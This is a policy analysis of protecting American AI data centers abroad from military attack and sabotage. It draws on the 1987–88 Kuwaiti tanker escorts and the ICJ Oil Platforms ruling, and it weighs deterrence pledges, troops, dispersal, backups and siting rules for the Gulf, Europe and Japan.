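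A host can use the same danger to bargain with Washington. Brookings warns that if American AI came to depend on foreign sites, the hosts could gain leverage over American decisions, and the United States might have to make new commitments to defend the sites. A Gulf government could ask for air defenses or a firmer promise of defense in return for letting a campus expand. It could also ask for a say over when the United States goes to war, since it would suffer much of the retaliation.

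A host's bargaining position improves once the campus exists. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because a foreign investor can choose among countries before it builds but can't take the mine or factory with it afterward. AI data centers fit this pattern only partly. The buildings and power lines stay, but the chips become outdated within several years, so the host needs Washington to keep approving new ones. If the host pushed too hard, it could lose that approval and be left with outdated chips.

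In a crisis, the host can also limit how Americans use the sites. It may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change its operations, and Brookings notes that even close allies' laws don't always match American interests. The mildest restriction would probably be a ban on military work, similar to Saudi Arabia's and the UAE's early refusal to let American forces attack Iran from their territory. Such a ban would also weaken an enemy's legal case for bombing the building. A complete shutdown would be much more drastic, because it would cut off banks and hospitals in the host country unless the government exempted them.

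Even a shutdown would do less damage than a missile, because the chips would survive. If a campus with 5 percent of the world's AI compute closed for a month, the world would lose about a day and a half of AI computing, while destroying the campus would cause a delay of about 20 days.

But pressure is also much safer for the rival. In the earlier example, an attack on a host's site gained the attacker 2 and carried an expected loss of 9. If diplomatic pressure had only a one in five chance of achieving the same gain, its expected gain would be 0.4. A 1 percent chance of serious retaliation, with a loss of 30, would bring an expected loss of 0.3, leaving a net gain of 0.1. A backlash like the one in South Korea could easily cancel that gain. Pressure still makes more sense than an attack for a rival that mainly wants American companies out of a country, especially if the host already had doubts.

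## Could the protection of Kuwaiti tankers in 1987–88 serve as a model?

The tanker operation could serve as a model only in part. In 1987 the United States put eleven Kuwaiti oil tankers under its own flag and sent warships to escort them, openly promising to defend a partner's property. It could make a similar promise about a data center, but the building would stay on the host's soil and under the host's law. The tanker operation also drew the US Navy into a small war with Iran that American officials had thought unlikely.

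### How the tankers became American

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and by 1984 both countries were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. Kuwait was officially neutral, but it lent Iraq money and let arms for Iraq pass through its ports. According to NDU Press (2022), Iran regarded Kuwait as almost a party to the war. From September 1986, Iran singled out ships that traded with Kuwait.

Kuwait asked both superpowers for help late that year. The United States treated the request as routine paperwork until it learned that the Soviet Union had offered to protect the ships. In March 1987 the United States offered to register all eleven tankers under the American flag and escort them. Kuwait accepted, but also chartered three Soviet tankers to keep a balance between the two powers. According to *War in the Persian Gulf*, a 1987 Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff report, other Gulf states thought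 Kuwait's approach to Moscow was a shrewd way to draw the Americans in.

In *A Report to the Congress on Security Arrangements in the Persian Gulf*, Secretary of Defense Weinberger (1987) set out the legal requirements for registering the Kuwaiti tankers as American ships. Each ship needed an American owner, an American captain and a Coast Guard inspection. A company with mostly American directors counted as an American owner, so Kuwait's state tanker company transferred the ships to a new American firm. The rest of the crew could be foreign if the ship stayed away from American ports. In return, Washington could control the tankers' movements, make sure they carried no war supplies and requisition them in a crisis. Weinberger argued that these ties made the ships' American nationality genuine, so no other state could dispute it.

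He gave three reasons for the operation: keeping Soviet influence out of the Gulf, supporting friendly governments there and protecting the flow of oil. The Senate staff suspected that the administration also wanted to repair its credibility after its secret arms sales to Iran were exposed. They doubted that the oil was in serious danger, since more and more of it traveled by pipeline. They also objected that the United States was taking Iraq's side. Iran usually attacked ships in response to Iraqi attacks, which made the American navy a "hostage of Iraqi war policy."

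### How Iran tested the promise

The first attack on an American ship came before the escorts began. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The US government accepted that this was a mistake and went ahead with its plan to escort the tankers.

Kuwaiti officials told the Senate staff that they had not originally asked for naval protection, because they believed Iran would never dare attack a ship flying the American flag. On July 24, during the first convoy, the reflagged tanker *Bridgeton* hit a mine. The administration had not prepared for mines, and the escorting warships finished the trip behind the tanker for their own protection. The United States did not retaliate, but in September American helicopters caught an Iranian vessel laying mines, and the Navy seized it.

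In October, three missile strikes near Kuwait's main oil port within eight days gave a rough idea of what the flag was worth.

| Date | Target | Link to the United States | American casualties | American response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 15 | Tanker *Sungari* | American owner, Liberian flag | None | No separate response |
| October 16 | Tanker *Sea Isle City* | American flag | Captain injured | Attack on two Iranian oil platforms |
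| October 22 | Kuwait's Sea Island oil terminal | None | None reported | Trade embargo, help with air defense |

The United States did not retaliate for the missile strike on the *Sungari*, so American ownership evidently wasn't enough (Los Angeles Times, *Iranian Missile Strikes U.S.-Owned Tanker in Gulf*). President Reagan did retaliate for the strike on the American-flagged *Sea Isle City*, although it had finished its escorted voyage and was in Kuwaiti territorial waters, according to his letter to Congress (Reagan Library, 1987). American policy at the time left the protection of ships there to Kuwait (Richer, 2024, *No Sense in Military Terms*). The flag may not have been Reagan's only reason, since the missile injured 18 people and was the second in two days.

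The Sea Island terminal is the closest parallel to a data center, because it was a fixed installation on the host's territory. Iran apparently took revenge for its platforms by hitting the terminal, which the American flag did not cover. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran attack begs question of US Gulf role* described Washington's dilemma. Retaliating would mean defending Kuwait itself and not only American ships, but if Washington did nothing, Iran might strike again. Washington chose a trade embargo, which was also a response to Iran's refusal to accept a UN ceasefire.

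The worst fighting came in 1988. On April 14 the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine, which injured ten sailors. Four days later, in Operation Praying Mantis, American forces attacked two more groups of oil platforms, sank one Iranian frigate and crippled another. On July 3 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Iran accepted the ceasefire later that month, though Richer attributes this more to Iran's exhaustion and Iraqi victories on land than to the American navy.

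Richer argues that neither side knew which actions the other would tolerate. Iran had fired missiles toward Kuwait in early September, and Kuwait had responded only by expelling five diplomats. Iran therefore had little reason to expect American destroyers to respond to another missile in the same waters. Weinberger had told Congress that a deliberate, open attack on an American-flagged ship was unlikely. He may have been right about what Iran intended, but the mines and missiles still hit American-flagged ships.

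### Were the escorted ships safer?

Escorted ships were probably safer, but the first months provide little evidence of this. By the end of 1987 the Navy had escorted 56 ships in 23 convoys, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tanker War* (1988). One of those ships, the *Bridgeton*, was hit. Only 1 to 2 percent of the ships in the Gulf were attacked, so about one hit would be expected among 56 ships even without an escort.

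The full record is more encouraging. The Navy completed about 127 escort missions, and the *Bridgeton* was apparently the only tanker damaged during one. If all the convoys were as large as the early ones, they included about 300 ships. At the average rate, three to six of those would have been hit. The result looks better still because ships trading with Kuwait probably faced a higher risk than average.

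Attacks on Kuwait's other trade seem to have continued at about the same pace once the escorts began. Attacks on ships sailing to or from its ports rose from 10 in 1986 to 40 in 1987, and 16 of those 40 came after the escorts started. That is about three a month, compared with three or four a month earlier in the year. Excluding a lull in the fighting that summer, the later rate was nearly four a month. The two counts come from different sources, so the comparison is rough.

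It is harder to establish whether Iran switched from escorted ships to unescorted ones. In the first seven months of 1987, Iran and Iraq each attacked 36 ships. In the last five months, Iran attacked 55 and Iraq 52. Since Iran usually responded to Iraqi attacks, it might have attacked more ships even without the American escorts. But Iran clearly could hurt Kuwait without attacking American-flagged ships. The reflagged ships carried mostly refined products and liquefied gas, while other ships carried most of Kuwait's crude oil. In December, Iranian attacks on three of those other ships reportedly endangered Kuwait's ability to fulfill some of its contracts.

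The United States broadened its limited promise of protection within a year. The escorts were at first under orders not to help ships under other flags, and in October 1987 the administration reportedly refused a request from its own commander to aid them. It relaxed this rule the following spring, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the wider protection of neutral ships as case by case.

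### The Oil Platforms judgment

Iran sued the United States over the attacks on its platforms, and the International Court of Justice (2003) found that the attacks did not qualify as self-defense. The United States had not claimed to be defending Kuwait or any other state, which would have required a request from that state. It therefore had to prove that Iran had attacked the United States itself.

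The Court was not convinced that Iran had fired the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*. American investigators had recovered no fragments of it, the satellite pictures were unclear, and the main witness had given his statement ten years after the attack. The Court added that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometers away could not have been aimed at that particular ship.

The Court also considered the *Texaco Caribbean*, an American-owned tanker that hit a mine in August 1987. The judges wrote that, whoever owned the ship, it was not flying an American flag, so an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. They found that the incidents before the first American raid, even taken together, did not amount to an armed attack. The Court took the mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts* more seriously and did not rule out that an attack on a single warship could justify self-defense.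 But it found the evidence against Iran inconclusive, and it judged Praying Mantis disproportionate to a mining that damaged one ship and killed no one.

Iran still won no compensation, because the Court found that the attacks had not interrupted oil trade between the two countries. *The Oil Platforms Case*, a legal study, criticizes the Court's treatment of self-defense as inadequate. The ruling came 15 years after the fighting, so it couldn't have restrained Reagan. A president today might ignore it, but allies might consider it when deciding whether to support retaliation.

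Under the Court's reasoning, a strike on a data center would not be an attack on the United States just because an American company owned it, so the legal case for retaliation would depend mainly on a request from the host. Iran's responsibility might be easier to prove than it was for the tankers, since a data center stays in one place and Iran has publicly threatened American ones. However, the Court gave little weight to a threat an Iranian leader made three months before the *Sea Isle City* was hit. Washington would want fragments of the weapon, which the host would have.

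### Could a data center get something like a flag?

A ship keeps its nationality wherever it sails, but a building is subject to the law of the country it stands in. This is true even of embassies and military bases, although their occupants have special rights. A data center also can't move, so its protectors would have to be ready day and night, while the Navy had to guard a tanker only during its passage.

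The simplest substitute would be for the United States to publish an official list of the data centers it intends to defend. Current proposals for an American declaration are looser than this. A list would change nothing in international law, but Washington could attach conditions like those for the tankers, such as American management and regular inspections. A ban on military work, the equivalent of the tankers' ban on war supplies, would disqualify the sites that American commanders needed most.

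A list can make the sites left off it more attractive to attack. In the earlier examples, a rival gained 2 from destroying a host's data center and lost 30 if the United States retaliated seriously. Suppose that, without a list, the rival puts the chance of retaliation at 10 percent for every site. Its expected loss is 3, so it attacks none of them. Washington then lists a few sites, and the rival concludes that the chance of retaliation for the unlisted ones is only 5 percent. The expected loss from attacking an unlisted site falls to 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2, so an attack becomes worthwhile. The *Sungari* and the Sea Island terminal were in the same position as the unlisted sites.

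A government lease would create a firmer connection. If an American agency rented a data center, a strike on it would hit a government facility, and Washington could more easily describe this as an attack on the United States. Weinberger took care to show that the tankers' ties to the United States were real. The agency would likewise need to use much of the building, because renting one room to protect a whole campus would look like a trick. A civilian research agency would be a safer tenant than the Pentagon, whose lease would help an attacker argue that the building was a military target.

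American soldiers on site would probably be the strongest deterrent. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression covers attacks on a state's armed forces, and the Court's remark about a single warship supports the same view. The soldiers could operate air defenses, for example, but they would also make the site look more like a military base. Civilian engineers would be a less reliable tripwire because their employer would probably evacuate them after a warning like the one Iran gave in March 2026.

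### What the promise could cost

Money was the smallest burden of the tanker operation. GAO's *Additional Costs to Government* (1987) reported that the armed forces expected to spend an extra $69 million from July through September 1987. A later estimate was $10 million to $15 million a month, or very roughly $350 million to $500 million a year in today's prices. That would be affordable for a group of campuses worth tens of billions of dollars. But the operation required nearly 30 ships and at least 15,000 people.

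Good defenses might still not reassure customers and insurers. A June 2026 article in CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* credited American warships with a near-perfect record of intercepting Iranian weapons, but the Strait of Hormuz was still closed at the time, three months after Iran had shut it. Defenders can also make terrible mistakes. The crew of the *Vincennes* had only minutes to identify the airliner it shot down, and soldiers guarding a data center near the airports of Dubai or Frankfurt could face the same decision.

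Retaliation can also become routine. In September 2026, President Trump approved a policy of attacking tankers in response to Iranian attacks on tankers, according to *Tanker war 2.0* (Vujanovic, 2026). A similar rule for data centers would favor Iran, which has no data center as valuable as a large American AI campus.

A protected host might take more risks, or leave more of its defense to Washington. When the Senate staff asked why Kuwait wasn't doing more to guard the convoys, an official replied, "They are your vessels now, it is your responsibility to protect them." The host's own wars could create a bigger problem. If the United States had formally promised to defend data centers in the UAE, Iran could have struck a data center there in response to one of the reported Emirati air raids of 2026, and Washington would have had to retaliate or break its promise.

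The tanker escorts ended in September 1988, soon after the ceasefire between Iran and Iraq. A data center might need protection for decades, and Washington could hardly withdraw that protection during a crisis without inviting an attack.

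## How could the United States protect data centers abroad?

The most reliable protection would be to train frontier models in the United States and ensure that customers could manage without any single foreign site. A public promise to retaliate would require little at first, but it could draw the United States into a war over an attack on a data center. Air defenses and underground data halls make sense mainly in the Gulf, where Iran has already attacked, and much less in Europe, where sabotage is more likely.

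### A declared policy

In a proposal for CSIS, Emily Harding suggests that the United States treat attacks on the assets of critical American companies as attacks on itself. This would aim to deter attackers through fear of punishment. She would leave the companies unnamed so that the promise could cover many of them without limiting the government's options. A published list would let a rival look for a company that Washington had left off.

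A vague promise doesn't have to be very convincing to protect an ordinary site. In the earlier example, a 7 percent chance of serious retaliation was enough to deter an attack. But if the site were worth 10 to the attacker instead of 2, the chance would have to be about 33 percent.

The main danger is that Washington makes a promise it doesn't want to keep. Large companies own offices, warehouses and cables as well as data centers. Harding wants Washington to answer the first test of its promise with decisive force. A literal reading of her policy would have required such force in April 2026, when debris from an intercepted weapon hit the facade of Oracle's building in Dubai. A rival could choose an equally awkward first test, and a president who ignored it would weaken the promise everywhere else. Leaving the companies unnamed would make it easier for the president not to respond, but rivals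 would know that.

A promise to protect data centers abroad would encourage companies to take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose that building in the Gulf saves a company $200 million a year but exposes it to an average of $300 million a year in war damage, so it should build elsewhere. If American protection reduces the expected damage to $100 million, the company gains by building in the Gulf, even if the protection costs taxpayers $500 million a year. Washington could limit this risk-taking by protecting only companies that keep backups abroad and pay for some of their own defenses.

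Harding also wants the government to share more intelligence with these companies, which complain that what they get is thin, inconsistent or late. Sharing more would cost little and wouldn't commit anyone to a war. The warning before the Vilnius fire may have helped a guard put it out quickly.

No official American policy along Harding's lines is publicly known. In November, *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026) still urged policymakers to consider physically protecting data centers. President Trump's most prominent statement on foreign data centers that month was a threat to tax the companies that build them.

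### American troops nearby

Reiter and Poast (2021) argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that a small tripwire force may not make an American promise much more believable. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. The United States also withdrew its forces after losing troops in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993.

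They also challenge the best-known success. Schelling thought the garrison in West Berlin held back the Soviet army, but the archives that have since opened contain no record of Soviet or East German leaders discussing an invasion of the city, even as a contingency. This weakens the example but doesn't quite refute it, since leaders might never have discussed an option they all knew was reckless.

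Reiter and Poast argue that larger forces deter because they can change the outcome of the fighting. North Korea did not invade in 1949, when the United States had a substantial force in the South, but it did in 1950, when only a small one remained. By then, however, the Communists had also won in China, among other changes.

Surveys also suggest that tripwires have a modest effect on the American public. Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018) describes an experiment in which Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave showed 1,200 people pairs of invented wars and randomly varied 15 details. The numbers below are approximate changes in support for American intervention.

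| Detail of the scenario | Change in support |
|---|---|
| The victim hosts thousands of American troops, rather than none | +3 points |
| The victim has an alliance treaty with the United States | +5 points |
| The operation will probably fail, rather than almost certainly succeed | −15 points |
| More than 10,000 American casualties, rather than several hundred | −17 points |

Nobody had attacked the troops in these scenarios. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward, 2021) used scenarios in which the enemy did attack them, and found that support for escalation still rose only modestly. The desire for revenge explained the rise better than concern about America's reputation did.

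This is hard to reconcile with Trump's use of lethal force in 2019 and 2020 after a militia killed one American. But a president can choose how to present such a death. Rachel Stein, whose research Reiter and Poast cite, found that a vengeful public rarely pushes a reluctant leader into war, though a leader who wants to fight can appeal to its anger. American deaths may therefore make retaliation easier for a president who wants it, without making it unavoidable.

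Other scholars are more confident that troops deter attacks. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even a small force makes it hard for the defender to back down, because of nationalism. Gartzke and Kagotani found in *Being There* (2017) that since the Second World War, deterrence has failed less often where more of America's military power was on the ally's territory, and more often where more of it was nearby. By that evidence, a battery of interceptors in the UAE would deter better than a destroyer offshore.

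The most useful troops for protecting a data center would be those who can shoot down incoming weapons. They would help even if their deaths would not prompt an American response. But they would do little against an arsonist. RAND points out in a study of American forces in Europe that researchers have paid much less attention to deterring hostile acts below the level of armed conflict.

American troops can also attract attacks. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base outside Abu Dhabi, according to Reuters. The base hosts American troops and came under attack during the 2026 war. Its air defenses might protect the campus, but missiles aimed at the base might hit the campus, and Iran has a reason to attack the base whether or not it cares about AI.

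Sending American troops to guard data centers may also weaken the host's own defense. *Tripwires & Free riders* (Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2018) found that citizens become significantly less willing to fight for their country once it hosts somewhere between 100 and 500 American troops. Japan, Germany and the UAE passed that level long ago, so a few hundred more would probably change little there.

### Spreading out and digging in

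The UAE, which plans to spread its five-gigawatt campus over several sites, was also considering building some of the data centers underground, according to Reuters. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, could go inside mountains. Those sites would have to be in the north or northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah, because most of the UAE is flat desert. The first gigawatt, which costs $30 billion, would stay where it is with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said only that work was going as planned and that it reviews the details continuously.

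Spreading capacity across more sites reduces what an attacker can gain from one successful attack. If ten 500-megawatt sites replaced the five-gigawatt campus, destroying one would remove only a tenth of the capacity. The actual improvement would be less than tenfold, because a few drones wouldn't destroy all of a ten-square-mile campus. Defenders would also have to guard ten places instead of one. And a rival that wanted to use the sites as hostages could destroy them one at a time, keeping each attack small enough that Washington might not respond.

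Splitting up a campus also makes it less useful for training, which needs fast connections between chips, but has less effect on inference, which is running trained models for users. A dispersed Emirati project would therefore be better suited to inference, which is also the work the United States would least mind losing.

Building underground protects the chips, which are the most expensive part of a data center and the slowest to replace. An attack could still shut the site down, because power and cooling depend partly on equipment at the surface. But waiting for building repairs is much less serious than waiting for a factory to make new chips. Reuters couldn't establish what the changes would cost.

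Air defense is expensive and cannot stop every attack. According to Soliman, 150 of the 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of the 5,208 drones (about 5 percent) that Iran launched up to May 6 got through. If each of 20 drones aimed at a campus had a 5 percent chance of hitting it, the chance of at least one hit would be 64 percent. A second layer of defense around the campus that stopped nine-tenths of the remaining drones would cut this to about 10 percent. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs more than $1 billion, which is affordable next to a $30 billion campus. But each interceptor costs about $4 million, perhaps a hundred times as much as an Iranian drone. The supply of interceptors is limited, and cities and bases need them too. Brookings warns that even costly defenses may not hold up against sustained swarms of cheap drones.

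### Copies in other countries

A customer that keeps a current copy of its data on another continent can stay in business after losing a data center. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf recovered this way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* doubts that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or Google could reasonably promise customers there that data centers won't be attacked again. The companies can, however, promise to keep current copies of customers' data on another continent.

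Keeping servers ready to take over a data center's work immediately costs far more than storing a copy of its data, because those servers otherwise stand idle. A full duplicate of a $30 billion campus would cost about another $30 billion. A company can reduce the expense by deciding in advance which work to interrupt in an emergency. If a site in Abu Dhabi failed, for example, a hospital's records system could move to servers in Frankfurt that had been generating advertising images.

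Data residency rules prevent many of the customers who most need copies of their data abroad from keeping them there, and a copy in Frankfurt would be subject to German courts and police. Estonia avoided this problem in 2017 by agreeing with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government data there with protections like those of an embassy. Ukraine changed its law shortly before the Russian invasion of 2022 to allow government data in the cloud, and CSIS considers storing data both inside and outside the country one of Ukraine's advantages in the war.

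The United States could make similar arrangements a condition of its protection. Gulf governments might object that storing copies abroad gives other countries power over their data. They could keep the encryption keys so that the host country couldn't read the copies, but the keys would have to remain accessible if the original site were destroyed. Neighboring countries would be a poor place for the copies, because Iran attacked all six Gulf monarchies.

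Backups do least for a frontier developer, which would mainly miss the chips.

### Keeping the most valuable work at home

Brookings argues that Washington should ask which work may be done in which countries and on what conditions, and it plans to publish a framework by the spring of 2027. The answer should depend on the host's laws, defenses and interests, and on who owns and operates the site. A chatbot for Japanese banks could run almost anywhere the banks allow, but a leading American developer's main training run would need tighter limits on location.

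Keeping frontier training in the United States reduces what an attacker gains from striking a data center abroad. In the earlier example, this was enough to make the attack no longer worthwhile. A siting rule can reduce the gain even if the American response stays the same, so it doesn't depend on anyone believing an American promise to respond.

A rule that covers only training might be too narrow. Developers also use existing models to research new ones, which Brookings counts as frontier development. Brookings cites a projection that inference, the running of trained models, will use more energy than training from 2027, though other analysts find the trend unclear. The United States could attach conditions to its export licenses for advanced chips, but it would have to check how the chips were used, and developers can switch them between training and inference. Limits on the size of a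 site would be easier for both the United States and its rivals to check. Visibility to rivals matters because a rival that mistakes an inference site for a secret training campus has the same reason to attack it as it would a real one.

Trump proposed a much cruder approach on November 20, 2026, when he said that companies could build data centers in other countries but would face a "tremendous tax." *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out a proposed site in Finland and said China would otherwise take all the data centers. He hadn't yet discussed the idea with his officials. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) notes that only Congress can impose federal taxes and that Trump didn't say whether he would ask it to.

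Such a tax would reduce the number of targets abroad, but it would not distinguish between Finland, a NATO member, and the UAE, or between a training campus and an inference site that needs to be near its users. It could also leave companies with too few places to build, since voters backed limits on data centers in 52 of the 53 American ballot measures held through November 2026. In *The Answer to America’s Data Center Problem*, Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026) favor global partnerships instead. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes the threatened tax as a new policy risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the Gulf.

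Some also argue that building in allied countries makes the competition over AI more stable. Allies that host important sites have some leverage over the United States, so they are more likely to get a share of the benefits. They may also be able to check whether American companies are keeping promises to develop AI safely. And because an attack on the sites would harm more countries, more of them would have a reason to oppose it.

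How much of this is true depends on what the host can see and control. A government that supplies land and electricity to a sealed building learns little about the models inside, and the United States has few reasons to let it learn more. Voters may also resent the building. Pine Gap, the joint American and Australian intelligence base near Alice Springs, has drawn protests for decades even though it is in the desert. Giving Japan a say in American AI would also give China little reason to feel safer. The allies' stake is a good reason to keep providing them with AI services from data centers on their soil, but the most important training runs don't need to be there.

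### Insurance and separate military sites

When Mohsen Rezaei threatened the data centers again in November, he said that no American family's investments would remain unaffected (Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). Insurance would weaken this kind of threat by spreading the loss. But ordinary property policies exclude war, and the cost of special coverage in the Gulf has risen.

Harding suggests that the American government could act as a backup insurer. Congress did something similar for terrorism in 2002, when private insurers had largely stopped covering it after the September 11 attacks. The premiums would be large, because a $30 billion campus with a 1 percent chance of total loss each year has an average annual loss of $300 million, and at 5 percent the figure is $1.5 billion. If the government charged less than the average loss, it would be subsidizing companies to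 build in dangerous places. If it charged the full amount, some companies would build elsewhere, which might be the best result. Insurance would help investors more than it would help American AI, because a payout can't produce new chips during a shortage.

Separating military from civilian computing would make attacks on the civilian part harder to justify. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) raises the concern that such attacks are easier to justify when the two share commercial clouds. Klonowska and Schmitt argue in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians once a war begins. The reported Emirati idea of putting military data inside mountains would achieve some separation.

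If the armed forces moved their work to separate data centers, they would lose part of the commercial cloud's appeal, since it is cheap and robust largely because many customers share it. A separate military site would also be a more obvious target. The separation would protect commercial data centers only if an enemy believed it was real, and Iran didn't need proof of military work to attack Amazon. The benefit might therefore lie mostly in winning the support of other governments after an attack.

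### Responding without starting a bigger war

The United States and a host country could agree in advance on a range of responses, from sanctions for a small act of sabotage to a strike on the unit that launched a missile. A milder response that is nearly certain can deter as well as a severe one that is doubtful, and it is less likely to lead to a general war. For example, a 90 percent chance of losing 10 units of value and a 30 percent chance of losing 30 both give the attacker an expected loss of 9. Prior agreement would also help the United States quickly get the host's request for help, which is usually necessary to justify retaliation legally.

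The two governments could count several linked attacks within a year as one large attack, to prevent an attacker from avoiding a stronger response by keeping each attack small. They would still have to agree on which attacks were linked.

If the scale of responses is fixed, a rival that knows it will lose one radar station for one server hall may decide that the exchange is worth it. To avoid this, the governments could keep the details secret and announce only that they have a plan. The host might also want a veto over the response, and in July 2026 Gulf leaders talked Trump out of a large attack on Iran.

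Retaliating against the enemy's own data centers seems proportionate but is a poor option for the United States, which has more of them to lose. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex in October 2026 were retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The exchange continued about a week later, when Ukraine hit another Russian site.

With China, a reliable way to communicate during a crisis might be worth more than any of these measures. If a fire or cyberattack shut down a data center near Tokyo, Beijing could deny involvement or explain what had happened before anyone retaliated. American officials could also explain the purpose of a new campus that looked suspicious to China. But a guilty government could use the same channel to lie, and either side could refuse to talk. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon,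 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Still, crisis channels cost almost nothing, so they are worth having even if they sometimes fail.

### What suits the Gulf, Europe and Japan

| Region | Main danger | Best-suited protection | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf | Missiles and drones if the war with Iran resumes | Limits on frontier training, copies on other continents, dispersal, air defense | A promise of decisive force after any hit |
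| Europe | Sabotage that is hard to attribute | Guards, shared warnings, joint investigations, insurance | Air defense for each site, more tripwire troops |
| Japan | Missile attacks late in a war over Taiwan | The existing treaty, copies in and outside Japan, crisis channels with China | A separate pledge for data centers |

Siting rules matter most in the Gulf, where data centers need the most expensive protection and American commitments are weakest. Gulf governments can afford interceptors and underground halls, and they want the campuses badly enough that Washington can ask them to pay. A broad American pledge would be risky because Iran could test it at any time with a single drone.

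In Europe, the cheapest measures are probably the best. Fences, guards and timely warnings can stop a hired arsonist more effectively than a Patriot missile battery, which isn't designed for that threat. European Union law also lets most data move freely among member states, so a company in Frankfurt can keep its backups in Ireland. The hardest part is getting allies to agree on who was responsible for an attack while they still care enough to act.

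The United States' defense treaty with Japan already covers all Japanese territory, and a separate promise to defend data centers might suggest that other buildings matter less. Interceptors would be more useful at the air bases than at data centers, because China has much stronger reasons to attack the bases. In a long war, Japanese banks would want a copy of their data abroad as well as in Tokyo and Osaka.
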